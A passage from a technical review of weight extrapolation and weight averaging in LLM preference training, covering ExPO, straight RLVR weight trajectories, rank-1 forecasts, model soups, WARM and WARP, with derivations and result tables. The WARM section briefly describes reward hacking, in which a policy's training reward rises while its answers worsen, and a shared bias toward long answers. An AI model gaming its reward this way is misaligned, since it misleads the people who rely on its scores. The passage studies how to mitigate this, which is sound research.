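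The baseline for a weight's R² is therefore about 0.44, not zero. The supervised run's median of 0.426 is almost exactly what weights with no trend would give. Those weights may still have had a trend, since a quick rise followed by a plateau could produce the same number. The RLVR medians of 0.73 to 0.87 are well above the baseline, so most of those weights probably did drift steadily. But by a rough calculation, a typical R² of 0.8 requires a total drift only about one and a half times the size of the random movement that accumulates over the run.

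A high R² also doesn't show that a trend will continue. The earlier curve 2γ − γ² is flat at γ = 1, yet a straight line fitted to it between 0 and 1 has an R² of 0.94. Justifying extrapolation would require checking the slope near the end of training, which can differ greatly from the slope of a line fitted to the whole run.

### Noise as an explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight path to noise in the training signal. The RLVR methods they studied give every token in a response the same credit, based on whether the final answer is correct. Training therefore penalizes a good step if a later mistake makes the answer wrong, and rewards a bad step if later reasoning corrects it. Over many updates these errors tend to cancel, leaving a push toward patterns common to many successful responses. Rarer patterns have too little effect to stand out from the noise.

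They measured a correlation below 0.03 between a single gradient and the main direction in which the weights move. This may also explain why raising the learning rate works less well than extrapolation. A higher learning rate multiplies each noisy step, whereas extrapolation multiplies the sum of many steps, in which much of the noise has already canceled. When they raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, accuracy on the AIME24 mathematics problems fell from 0.42 to 0.32. In Zheng and colleagues' DPO experiments, a higher learning rate also gave a lower reward than extrapolation.

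One test of the explanation added noise to supervised fine-tuning, whose signal is normally much cleaner. Token noise reversed the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens. Sequence noise kept a random-length opening of each example and randomly reversed the sign of the loss for the whole opening. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582 with token noise and to 0.568 with sequence noise. As token noise increased further, R² peaked and then fell.

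The result agrees with their prediction, but both figures are well below the figure for any RLVR run. Reversing signs also weakens the average gradient, which is halved if a quarter of the tokens push the wrong way. The noisy runs may have straighter paths partly because they learn more slowly and take longer to level off. A clean run with a lower learning rate would help separate the two effects.

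### A bound on how far the gradient turns

Wang and colleagues also give a theorem, which concerns GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. It leaves out the KL penalty and GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Let φ(τ) be the gradient at θ0 of the log-probability of response τ, and let v be the average of φ over correct responses. Let p be the current success rate, σ = √(p(1 − p)) its standard deviation, and δ = θ − θ0 the weight change so far. The theorem bounds the distance between the training gradient g and a multiple of v:

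‖g − (p/σ)v‖ ≤ (1/σ)(‖K‖ + 2κ)‖δ‖ + (2CL/σ)‖δ‖².

K is the covariance of φ among correct responses, so it is larger when those responses pull the weights in more varied directions. κ is an upper bound on how fast φ changes as the weights move. L is the maximum length of φ, and C measures the curvature of the response probabilities.

At θ0 the right-hand side is zero and the gradient is exactly (p/σ)v. The average of φ over all responses is zero there, so subtracting the mean reward has no effect and only the correct responses contribute. As training changes the weights, the gradient may turn, but the bound limits how much. If the bound stays small compared with (p/σ)‖v‖, training keeps moving the weights in nearly the same direction.

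The theorem explains less than it seems to, because any smooth objective has a nearly constant gradient over a short enough distance. How much it explains depends on the size of the constants. The bound doesn't include noise in the credit for individual tokens, and it gets looser as correct responses become more varied. The theorem therefore supports an explanation based on the lazy regime more than one based on noise.

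The weights can change speed even when their direction is constant. The factor p/σ equals √(p/(1 − p)), which rises from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate goes from 20% to 80%. With plain gradient descent, the weights would follow a straight path but move four times as fast at the end as at the start. A forecast that assumed constant speed would be wrong about the weights at a particular training step, but the direction would be just as useful.

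### Whether small updates are the cause

The theorem requires a small weight change, but Wang and colleagues argue that small updates aren't the main reason for the straight path. They found an average R² above 0.7 even among weights that changed by more than 5%, and a tenfold increase in the learning rate hardly changed the median R². They also ruled out the AdamW optimizer as the cause, since plain stochastic gradient descent gave a median of 0.810. They ruled out earlier supervised fine-tuning because the path was just as straight when RLVR began from a base model.

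They are right that small steps alone can't make a path straight, because a random walk is just as crooked at any scale. But a 5% change in a weight may still be small enough for the lazy regime, which depends on how far the weights move relative to the curvature of the outputs. Their experiments show that the training path can be straight even when the updates aren't especially small. For ExPO, it matters more whether the outputs would still respond linearly to a larger change in the weights, which the experiments don't establish.

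### One direction per weight matrix

Two other studies suggest that RLVR changes each weight matrix mainly in one direction. Both use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices, ordered by size. A rank-1 matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, applied SVD to the total change in each weight matrix. They kept only the largest component, scaled it up to the length of the whole change, and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting models had 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning accuracy.

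Stretching accounts for much of this result. In a run with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm related to GRPO, the largest piece was only 19.3% as long as the full change, so stretching it to the full length made it about five times as long. Across different amounts of stretching, accuracy peaked at about 0.7 times the full length, still more than three times the piece's original length. In effect, this method extrapolates along one part of the weight change and discards the rest.

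Cai and colleagues also report that this piece changes linearly, with an average R² of 0.914, but they fitted its direction to the model's accuracy, not to the training step. Accuracy and weights both change steadily during training, so they would correlate even if neither depended closely on the other. The direction also has thousands of components, so the fit has many ways to match a limited number of checkpoints.

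Wei, Zhu and colleagues, in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (May 2026), applied SVD to the training trajectory of each weight matrix. They stacked the matrix's changes from θ0 at every training step and found the single direction that best described them. The distance moved in that direction grew almost linearly with time, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. In one typical matrix, this direction accounted for 81.4% of the variance that the top five directions covered.

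These figures are not decisive, because a random walk produces similar ones. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that for a long walk without drift in a very high-dimensional space, the first principal component accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance, and the position along it traces half a cosine wave. Half a cosine wave is nearly straight, so regressing it on time gives an R² of 0.986.

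Wei and colleagues measured changes from θ0 without subtracting the average position, which slightly changes the results expected by chance. A similar calculation for that case gives a chance R² of 0.96, with the first direction accounting for 84% of the variance in the top five. Their R² above 0.98 is only slightly higher, and their 81.4% is slightly lower. Choosing the best direction after the fact makes almost any long trajectory look simple. The fits to individual weights are stronger evidence of drift, because nobody selected those directions to match the trajectory.

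In real training, the path of the weights is probably between a straight line and a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their theory with two image classifiers and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift.

### Forecasting later checkpoints

Forecasting later steps is a better test than fitting past ones, because the early steps of a random walk without drift contain no information about the later ones, so continuing in the same direction shouldn't help.

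Wei and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps and compared several forecasts based on the first 15% of the run, or 20% for the largest model. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Before RLVR | After 500 steps | ExPO | Line through two checkpoints | Rank-1 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 70.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% |
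| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 87.4% |

The rank-1 forecast came close to full training on all three. A line through two checkpoints did nearly as well on two of them, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on SVD. ExPO also extends a line through two checkpoints, so its lower scores must come from the choice of checkpoints or step length. Wei and colleagues used a fixed step length, α, for ExPO.

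Forecasts much further ahead were unreliable. Models predicted from the first 50 steps of the Qwen3-8B run scored 86.2% for step 400, but 57.4% for step 750 and only 22.7% for step 1,000. Using the first 125 steps instead raised the score for step 1,000 to 85.6%. For Qwen3-4B, however, the same change lowered that score from 78.3% to 50.9%.

Cai and colleagues made similar forecasts from the first 40% of training. With DAPO on Qwen3-8B, extrapolation raised the average over six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for the finished model. It recovered about two-thirds of the remaining gain with a second algorithm and about half with a third. They chose the step by aiming for the finished model's accuracy on one of the benchmarks, which a developer who had stopped training early wouldn't know.

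These results support the claim that accuracy keeps rising along the line, which ExPO relies on. They are weaker evidence that training would have followed the line, since the rank-1 forecast for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B matched the trained model's accuracy at step 500 even though the forecast weights had diverged from the actual ones.

Wang and colleagues met the same limit on distance in their forecasts from steps 0 and 300, which peaked near step 900. Their remedy, periodic re-grounding, alternates between training and extrapolation. The model first trains normally for m steps. It then repeats the average change from those steps n times without computing any gradients, and the next round of training corrects the direction. For the same number of actual training steps, this raised the average over three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark:

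| Actual training steps | Standard RLVR | With re-grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 43.5% | 45.6% |
| 800 | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| 1,200 | 45.9% | 46.8% |

All the mathematics scores improved, while the coding score fell slightly at 200 and 1,200 steps. The speedup depends heavily on the target accuracy. A schedule that followed every 20 steps of training with 100 of extrapolation reached an AIME24 accuracy of 0.38 after 180 actual training steps. Standard training needed 1,100, which gives the paper's headline speedup of 6.1 times. A schedule that alternated 100 steps of each took 900 actual steps to reach 0.40, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

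They also extrapolated logits, as DeRa does, and improved on standard training by an average of 1.9 percentage points across the same four benchmarks. They attribute this to the damage that late training can do to a model. The weights stopped moving linearly around the time of entropy collapse, when a policy becomes so confident that it hardly explores. Extrapolating from earlier checkpoints may avoid that damage. If so, part of the benefit comes from departing from the path training would have taken.

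### Testing the response directly

In *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how log-probabilities respond to a chosen change in the weights, which none of these experiments isolates. They used a token's log-ratio, log(πθ/πref), which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β.

Suppose several specialists start from the same θ0, and specialist k has weight change Δk and log-ratio rk. Expanding both the logits and the softmax constant to first order gives

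log(πθ/πref) ≈ Σ λk rk, for θ = θ0 + Σ λkΔk.

Adding weight changes then adds the log-ratios with the same coefficients, with an error that grows with the square of the distances moved. For a single aligned model with λ = γ, the formula becomes log(πγ/π0) ≈ γ log(π1/π0), which is the step required for the argument about weaker KL penalties.

The test used three specialist models, one each for mathematics, coding and instruction following, which were trained by reinforcement learning from the same 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3-3B. Adding their three weight changes, multiplied by a common scale, to the starting model's weights gave a merged model. The test compared this model's actual log-ratios with the predicted ones on 38 million tokens. The R² was 0.935 at a scale of 0.75 and 0.557 at a scale of 1.5. At the larger scale, the merged model's average benchmark score had also dropped to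 22.5, below the starting model's 25.4.

These scales apply to three changes at once, whereas γ scales the change for one aligned model. If the three changes are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, a scale of 0.75 moves the weights 1.3 times as far as one specialist's training did, and a scale of 1.5 moves them 2.6 times as far. These distances would correspond to α = 0.3 and α = 1.6. If so, the response is close to linear over the steps ExPO usually takes and far from linear over much longer ones.

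The merged model is also harder to predict than ExPO, because its prediction combines three separate measurements. For a single model, the prediction is exact at γ = 1 and has to hold only for the remaining distance. However, the regression had a free slope and intercept, so a high R² shows only that the actual log-ratios are nearly proportional to the predicted ones. If they are all larger or smaller by some factor, extrapolation would still act like a weaker penalty, but not one of strength β/γ.

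Liu, Zhuang and colleagues use the unexplained share, 1 − R², as a warning that needs no labeled data. When they trained a merged model further on mathematics, the weights moved only 22% as far as they had in the original merge, yet the unexplained share reached 0.72. Part of that share reflects the new training's own effect on the outputs rather than curvature, because they kept the old prediction. Still, the short move had changed the log-ratios a great deal. When they reduced the move to one-eighth of its length, the unexplained share fell to 0.07.

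The same check would work for ExPO. Before using a judge model to compare answers, one could run the starting, aligned and extrapolated models on a fixed set of texts and measure how closely the log-ratios at each α follow the prediction.

### From checked answers to preference training

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Wang and colleagues leave open whether RLHF, with its learned reward model, has the same dynamics. Wei and colleagues studied only GRPO on three Qwen models.

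Like RLVR, online RLHF trains on the model's own answers and uses a single score for the whole answer to determine how training treats each token. If noisy credit makes the training path straighter in RLVR, it should do so in online RLHF too. But a reward model adds its own systematic errors, which don't cancel over many updates. A bias toward long answers, for example, would contribute to the steady drift, and extrapolation would amplify it.

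Offline DPO is less similar, because it learns from a fixed set of answers. Cai and colleagues included one DPO run, trained on preferences between steps in mathematical solutions. They compared it with other methods by keeping only the largest piece of each matrix's change and stretching it as before. The table shows accuracy on the MATH-500 problems as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

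| Method | Average length of the weight change | Accuracy with one piece per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO (online reinforcement learning) | 0.01 | 100% |
| DPO (offline) | 0.79 | 62% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (offline) | 10.75 | 2.5% |

DPO's weight change was 79 times as long as DAPO's and much less concentrated in one direction. The base model can already solve many of these problems, so 62% of the trained accuracy may include little of what DPO taught. A single direction per matrix therefore describes this DPO run poorly, and there is no reason to expect it to describe DPO on general human preferences any better. At 2.5%, the altered supervised fine-tuning model hardly worked, probably because stretching one piece to the length of such a large change did serious damage.

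DPO's training path also seems to bend, since the peak reward in Zheng and colleagues' controlled runs was lower after 40% of the data. Yet ExPO improved all seven finished DPO models in the twelve-model test, so the straight paths found in RLVR can't be the general explanation for ExPO's success.

A linear response is more likely to carry over, because it depends more on the network and the size of the weight change than on the source of the reward. The DeRa experiments on Zephyr-7b-beta, a DPO model, provide some indirect evidence. If the response were perfectly linear, combining weights would have produced the same model as combining logits. In the experiments, combining weights performed only somewhat worse than combining logits.

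## Why averaging several runs or checkpoints reduces error

ExPO works from a single aligned model, so it amplifies all the random effects of that model's training along with the useful part of Δθ. Another option is to train two models from the same θ0 and average their weights. Runs that see the preference data in different orders end at different weights, and their average can score higher than either. The runs may also differ in learning rate, as they did for the two SFT checkpoints behind *Olmo 3*, or the averaged models may be checkpoints from different steps of one run.

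### Better than the mean, but not always better than the best

One argument for averaging needs only that ω is concave over the region between the models, meaning that it never bends upward there. A straight line between two points on a concave curve lies on or below the curve. Halfway along, the height of the line is the mean of the two scores, and the height of the curve is the score of the averaged model. With w1, …, wM for the weights of M trained models and w̄ for their average, the same reasoning gives Jensen's inequality:

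ω(w̄) ≥ [ω(w1) + … + ω(wM)] / M.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best individual model, which a developer could simply keep instead. Suppose ω = −x² along the line between two models. If they lie at x = 0 and x = 2, they score 0 and −4. The average, at x = 1, scores −1, which is better than their mean score of −2 but worse than the first model. If they lie at x = −1 and x = 1.2, they score −1 and −1.44, and the average scores −0.01, better than either. In general, if the curvature is a constant b and the models are a distance D apart, the average scores bD²/8 above the mean. It beats the better model only when the two scores differ by less than bD²/4.

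The averaged model scores higher than the mean of the individual models only because ω is curved. If ω were exactly linear, as the first-order argument for extrapolation assumes, the averaged model would score exactly that mean. The same curvature makes a long extrapolation overshoot.

Developers usually fine-tune a model several times with different settings and keep the version that does best on held-out data. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that averaging the weights of these versions often gave a better model. Researchers still call such an average a soup.

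### Noise cancels and shared bias does not

To see when an average should beat the best run, split the weights of each run into two parts, wi = μ + εi. The first, μ, is where runs of this kind end on average, and εi is the deviation caused by the data order and other accidents of run i. If H is the matrix of downward curvature near μ, the expected score of a single run is

E[ω(wi)] = ω(μ) − ½E[εiᵀHεi].

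The first-order term vanishes because the deviations average to zero. The second-order term, the curvature loss from scatter, remains because a deviation in any direction lowers the score.

The average of M runs deviates from μ by the mean of the εi. Multiplying out its curvature term gives M² products. M of them pair a run with itself, and the other M(M − 1) pair two different runs. If a product of the second kind is on average ρ times as large as one of the first, dividing by M² shows that averaging multiplies the loss by

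(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M.

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs' deviations, weighted toward directions in which ω bends sharply. With M = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is (1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.4, so averaging removes 60% of the loss.

| Correlation ρ | 2 runs | 4 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
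| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The factor never falls below ρ, so two unrelated runs do better than ten runs with a correlation of 0.5.

Averaging leaves ω(μ) unchanged. If every run learns to write long answers because the reward model scores them highly, that tendency is part of μ, and the average keeps all of it. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), which averages reward models, acknowledges that if each one relies mainly on the length of a summary, the average probably will too.

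The formula also shows that the common advice to make the runs diverse doesn't always hold. More scatter increases the gain from averaging, but only because each run is worse to begin with. Diversity helps when it lowers ρ, or when it turns a shared error into one that differs between runs. For example, a learning rate that is slightly too high biases every run that uses it, but if other runs use a rate that is slightly too low, the resulting errors differ between runs and averaging can reduce them.

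Averaging does not help a run that has already reached its optimum. In *USA*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show that, to second order, merging a model at a minimum of its own loss can only raise that loss, by at most half the largest curvature times the squared distance the weights move. Their models were trained on different subjects, such as mathematics and science, and some merges scored below the single-subject model. The same limit applies to runs with the same goal, which gain from averaging only if each run misses the optimum for the score in question in a different direction.

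### Averaging weights as a cheap form of ensembling

Ensembling, or averaging the predictions of several models, is a much older way to reduce noise than weight averaging. Averaging the models' weights can give nearly the same predictions while running only one model.

To see why, expand an output h, such as a reward or a logit, around the averaged weights:

h(wi) = h(w̄) + ∇h(w̄) · (wi − w̄) + second-order terms.

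Averaging the predictions over the runs removes the first-order term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The mean prediction therefore differs from the averaged model's prediction only by second-order terms. In the toy model, whose output is the product of its two weights, the runs that ended at (1.04, −0.58) and (0.98, −0.56) have outputs of −0.6032 and −0.5488. The mean of these outputs is −0.5760, and the averaged weights, (1.01, −0.57), give −0.5757.

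This approximation requires a milder assumption about the network than treating ExPO as a weaker KL penalty does, because the runs only have to be close to each other, even if they are all far from θ0.

Early studies, including *Model soups*, compared averaging weights with averaging predictions for models that shared one objective but differed in hyperparameters. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a harder case, with models trained for different objectives. They used value models, which estimate how much reward the finished answer will earn for each possible next token and can steer another model as it writes. For three pairs of objectives, they averaged the weights of the value models and compared the resulting model with a weighted sum of the separate models' predictions.

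For helpfulness and harmlessness, weight averaging and ensembling reached nearly identical combinations of rewards. For helpfulness and humor, the ensemble was slightly better with one type of value model and about equal with the other. For the faithfulness and quality of summaries, one of the averaged models beat its ensemble. Runs with the same goal but different seeds should be easier to average than any of these, if their final weights are closer together.

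### Why the runs need a shared start

All of this assumes that weights between those of the runs also give a working model. For networks trained separately from scratch, they usually don't. In the toy model, the weights (1.00, −0.50) and (−1.00, 0.50) both give an output of −0.50, so the two models compute the same function, but their average, (0, 0), gives an output of zero. Real networks have many more equivalent sets of weights, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two runs from scratch can end up with different orderings, and averaging them then combines unrelated weights.

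The usual explanation for linear mode connectivity between fine-tuned models is that pretraining settles the network's arrangement and fine-tuning rarely moves far enough to change it. In the WARM paper, Ramé and colleagues say the property holds when accuracy at every point on the line between two models is at least the corresponding weighted average of the accuracies at the ends. They found that it holds for reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and note that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even when these share their random initial weights. The runs therefore need to share the long pretraining, which the two Mistral-7B-Instruct releases that collapsed under ExPO didn't have in common. They don't need to start from an identical fine-tuned checkpoint, since averaging still worked for reward models that began at different steps of one SFT run.

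Linear mode connectivity is an observation about how models on the line between two others perform, and it doesn't explain why they perform that way. The observed inequality is the same one that concavity implies along that line.

### Averaging reward models

WARM averages the weights of reward models, which are trained before the policy. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several small reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from a larger model, PaLM-L. The runs differed in data order, learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and starting SFT checkpoint. They then averaged the models' weights equally and used the result as the reward model for reinforcement learning.

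On 92,000 pairs of summaries from other models, averaging two reward models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, with all accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging weights and averaging predictions gave almost the same curves, as the expansion predicts.

The effect on the policy was far larger. A policy trained for 3,500 steps against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. It won 99.8% against the starting model. The judge was PaLM-L, which had also written the training labels, so these figures measure how well the policy satisfied that labeler rather than people. Ramé and colleagues also used a separate, larger reward model as a control, and it ranked the policies the same way. The control scores also showed reward hacking, in which a policy's training reward rises while its answers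 get worse. Every policy's control score eventually fell, but it fell later when more reward models were averaged. Averaging ten models delayed the decline longer than averaging six but did not raise the peak score.

Such a small gain in accuracy may matter so much because the reward model is used for reinforcement learning. A fixed test set contains few of the answers that a given reward model badly overrates, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward exactly those answers. If each reward model overrates different ones, averaging the models leaves far fewer overrated answers for the policy to find.

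Ramé and colleagues also compared weight averaging with ensembling after swapping 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model memorized less of the swapped data, agreeing with the wrong labels less often than the ensemble did. It was also more accurate on summaries from new sources.

Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer model. Each run learns feature j with probability pj, and uses it only if both layers have learned it. An ensemble of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to pj. In the averaged network, both layers carry the feature at strength pj, so its weight is proportional to pj². Suppose 90% of runs learn to check whether a summary is accurate, and 20% pick up some quirk of the mislabeled pairs. The ensemble favors the useful feature by 4.5 to 1, and the averaged network favors it by about 20 to 1. The model assumes that features don't overlap and that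 a run learns each one completely or not at all, so the exact square shouldn't be taken literally. In this model, averaging doesn't weaken a feature that every run learns, even a bad one.

### A moving average as the anchor

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged policies at three stages. The last stage moves the result back toward its starting model.

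The first stage changes the KL penalty. In place of θ0, the policy stays close to an exponential moving average of its own weights, which follows it during training:

anchor ← 0.99 · anchor + 0.01 · policy.

The anchor is a weighted average of all the checkpoints so far, with each checkpoint's weight halving about every 69 steps. With θ0 as a fixed anchor, a penalty of β = 0.1 limited the reward to about −0.62, and β = 0.01 limited it to about −0.46. With no penalty, the divergence from the starting model reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. The moving anchor with β = 0.1 matched the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 at small divergences and kept improving after the fixed anchor had leveled off.

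Noise cancellation can explain only part of the improvement. An anchor that follows the policy also weakens the penalty for moving away from θ0, much as the reference resets did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. Ramé and colleagues evaluated the moving average itself in runs that kept θ0 as the anchor, which separates the two effects. At a given divergence, the averages earned at least as much reward as the policies. So averaging seems to help somewhat even when it doesn't change the penalty.

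*Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) replaces the reference model with a soup and reports better results than PPO with Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The soup also lets the policy move further from its starting point, so either of those two explanations could account for the better results.

### Merging policies from separate runs

In WARP's second stage, Ramé and colleagues merged policies from separate runs that differed only in the order of the prompts. The weight changes from two such runs were about the same length and nearly perpendicular in every layer. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles between 40° and 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes the runs diverge more because each policy trains on its own answers, while supervised runs all train on the same text.

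If each run's weight change is a common part plus independent noise, the cosine of the angle between two runs' changes equals the common part's share of the squared length. The cosine of a right angle is zero, so almost all of the movement was specific to each run, even though both runs had learned to earn more reward. Much of that movement may lie in directions that barely affect the outputs, so the angle can't be used to calculate ρ, which depends on curvature.

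Because the weight changes are perpendicular, their plain average is also shorter than the changes themselves. The average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is 71% as long as each, and the average of five is 45% as long. Plain averaging therefore reduced the KL divergence from the starting model, but it increased the reward less than spherical interpolation of the weight changes, which keeps their original length. Ramé and colleagues preferred spherical interpolation, although it led to a slightly larger divergence. The merged policy had a higher reward than either of the two policies it combined, and mixing them equally worked best. Merging up to five policies further improved the trade-off between reward and divergence.

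The table shows preference scores against three other models. Each comparison counts 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points depending on how clear the preference is, and the points are negative if the other model wins.

| Policy | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
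| WARP, third round | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The cleanest comparison is between the second and third rows, where the first round adds 0.05 to 0.07 points but requires twice the training. Each later round starts from the previous round's result and trains two more policies, so its gains combine the effects of averaging and extra training. The gains stop after the third round. The third-round model also scored 66.8% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 7B 1.1, but Google trained that release separately, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of merging.

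As the theory predicts, merging did not remove a bias that every run shared, a preference for longer answers learned from the same reward model. Answers got longer as the policies moved away from the starting model, and at the same divergence from it, the third-round policies produced longer answers than the first-round ones.

### Checkpoints from a single run

Averaging checkpoints from one run would take much less compute, since it needs no second run, but the results in preference training are disappointing so far. In the WARP experiments, averaging the checkpoints at steps 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 of one run gave no improvement. In the WARM experiments, averaging two checkpoints of the same reward model helped less than averaging two separate runs. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because late checkpoints are too similar and earlier ones are worse.

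A random walk with drift, which resembles the path of real training, shows how serious this problem is (own calculation). Suppose the useful weight change grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each step adds independent noise. The average of those four checkpoints then has 83% of the final checkpoint's useful change and 76% of its noise variance. Interpolating between θ0 and the final checkpoint at γ = 0.83 keeps the same useful change but only 69% of the noise variance. Under these assumptions, averaging is worse than interpolating because the checkpoints share all the noise from the first 6,000 steps.

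The calculation differs for a run that has stopped making progress and fluctuates around a fixed point. Checkpoints far enough apart then have nearly independent noise, and averaging them loses no progress, so it works almost as well as averaging separate runs. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* that, in most theories, checkpoint averaging helps by finding wide, flat regions of the loss. This is compatible with the noise explanation if the run moves around the sides of a broad basin, because the average then lies nearer the middle. Preference training is often short and still making progress when it ends, as the falling DPO loss of zephyr-7b-dpo at θ1 showed, so it is closer to the first case, a run that is still drifting.

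The length of fine-tuning before merging also affects the merged model's error. Li and colleagues prove a bound in which more fine-tuning steps reduce the error from failing to fit the training data but increase the error from sensitivity to which examples were in that data. Merged models should therefore improve with longer training and then get worse, as they did in some tests on image classifiers trained for different tasks. In WARP, merged policies were still improving at 9,000 steps, the longest run Ramé and colleagues tried.

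### Averaging first, then extrapolating

Averaging makes it worthwhile to extrapolate further, even though an average lies between models and extrapolation goes beyond them. A small formula that combines the two arguments illustrates why, but it is not a result from any of these papers.

Start from the earlier quadratic model, in which the score at position γ has slope a and curvature b, and let the weight change contain noise as well. Extrapolation multiplies the noise by γ, so its curvature loss grows with γ². Averaging M independent runs divides that loss by M. The expected gain over the starting model is

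aγ − ½bγ² − ½(n/M)γ²,

where n is the noise cost of a single run. The gain is largest at

γ = a / (b + n/M).

With a = 2 and b = n = 1, the best position for a single run is γ = 1, so extrapolating it would make it worse. For an average of four runs, the best position is 2/1.25 = 1.6.

| Runs averaged | Gain at γ = 1 | Best γ | Gain at best γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
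| 4 | 1.38 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Averaging four runs adds 0.38 without extrapolation, and extrapolating the average adds another 0.22. If the noise in the M runs has pairwise correlation ρ, the noise term n/M becomes n(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M. With ρ = 0.2, the best position for four runs falls to 1.43.

WARP already combines averaging with something like extrapolation. For two policies with equal weight, spherical interpolation takes the plain average of the weight changes in each layer and scales it by 1/cos(Ω/2), where Ω is the angle between them. At 90° the factor is 1.41, so the method amounts to averaging two runs and then applying ExPO with α = 0.41. Ramé and colleagues also extrapolated plain averages directly, up to γ = 2. The results matched spherical interpolation at small divergences but seemed to fall behind at large ones. The two methods differ here only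 in how much they scale each layer, so any real gap must come from that.

Keeping the original length is convenient, but the formula does not make it the best choice in general. If γ = 1 is best for a single run, a stretch of 1.41 is best for two only when n is about 1.4 times b. That stretch is too large if there is less noise and too small if there is more. A developer with several runs would do better to search for γ after averaging, as ExPO does for a single model, and should expect a larger value than any of the runs would need alone.

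## Averaging models trained toward different goals

A single score is enough to rank training runs that share a goal, but developers often want a model to meet two goals that conflict. For example, they may want an assistant to please its users and still translate well, or a summary to be both complete and accurate. Averaging the weights of two models, each better at one goal, can produce a better compromise than either model.

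A simple benchmark for such a compromise is to send each prompt to one of the two models at random. If a share λ of the prompts goes to the second model, both scores are weighted means of the two models' scores, so changing λ traces a straight line from one pair of scores to the other. Averaging the weights is an improvement if the merged model's scores lie above that line. By Jensen's inequality, applied to each score separately, they can't lie below it if both scores are concave along the line between the two models' weights.

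### How a lower preference score can still be a gain

The simplest pair to average is an aligned model and its starting model. Preference training often weakens some of a model's other abilities (the alignment tax). Averaging moves the aligned model's weights back toward θ0, which recovers part of those abilities but lowers the preference score.

Suppose the preference score rises by 1.5γ − 0.5γ² along the line, so that the full gain from training is 1, while the score on a reading test falls by 4γ² points. The reading loss grows slowly at first because we assume the reading score peaks at θ0, so its slope there is zero. Suppose also that a developer values the full preference gain as much as six points on the reading test.

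| γ | Preference gain | Reading loss | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 2.75 |
| 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 9.0 | −2.25 |

The best compromise, at γ = 0.64, gives up 24% of the preference gain and avoids 59% of the reading loss. The last part of the line before θ1 is a poor tradeoff, since the final hundredth adds 0.5% of the preference gain and 2% of the reading loss. Yet the preference score keeps rising until γ = 1.5.

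### Measuring the alignment tax

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured this trade-off on OpenLLaMA-3B. They taught the model to follow instructions, then aligned it by rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the current model writes 32 answers to every prompt and trains on the one a reward model scores highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

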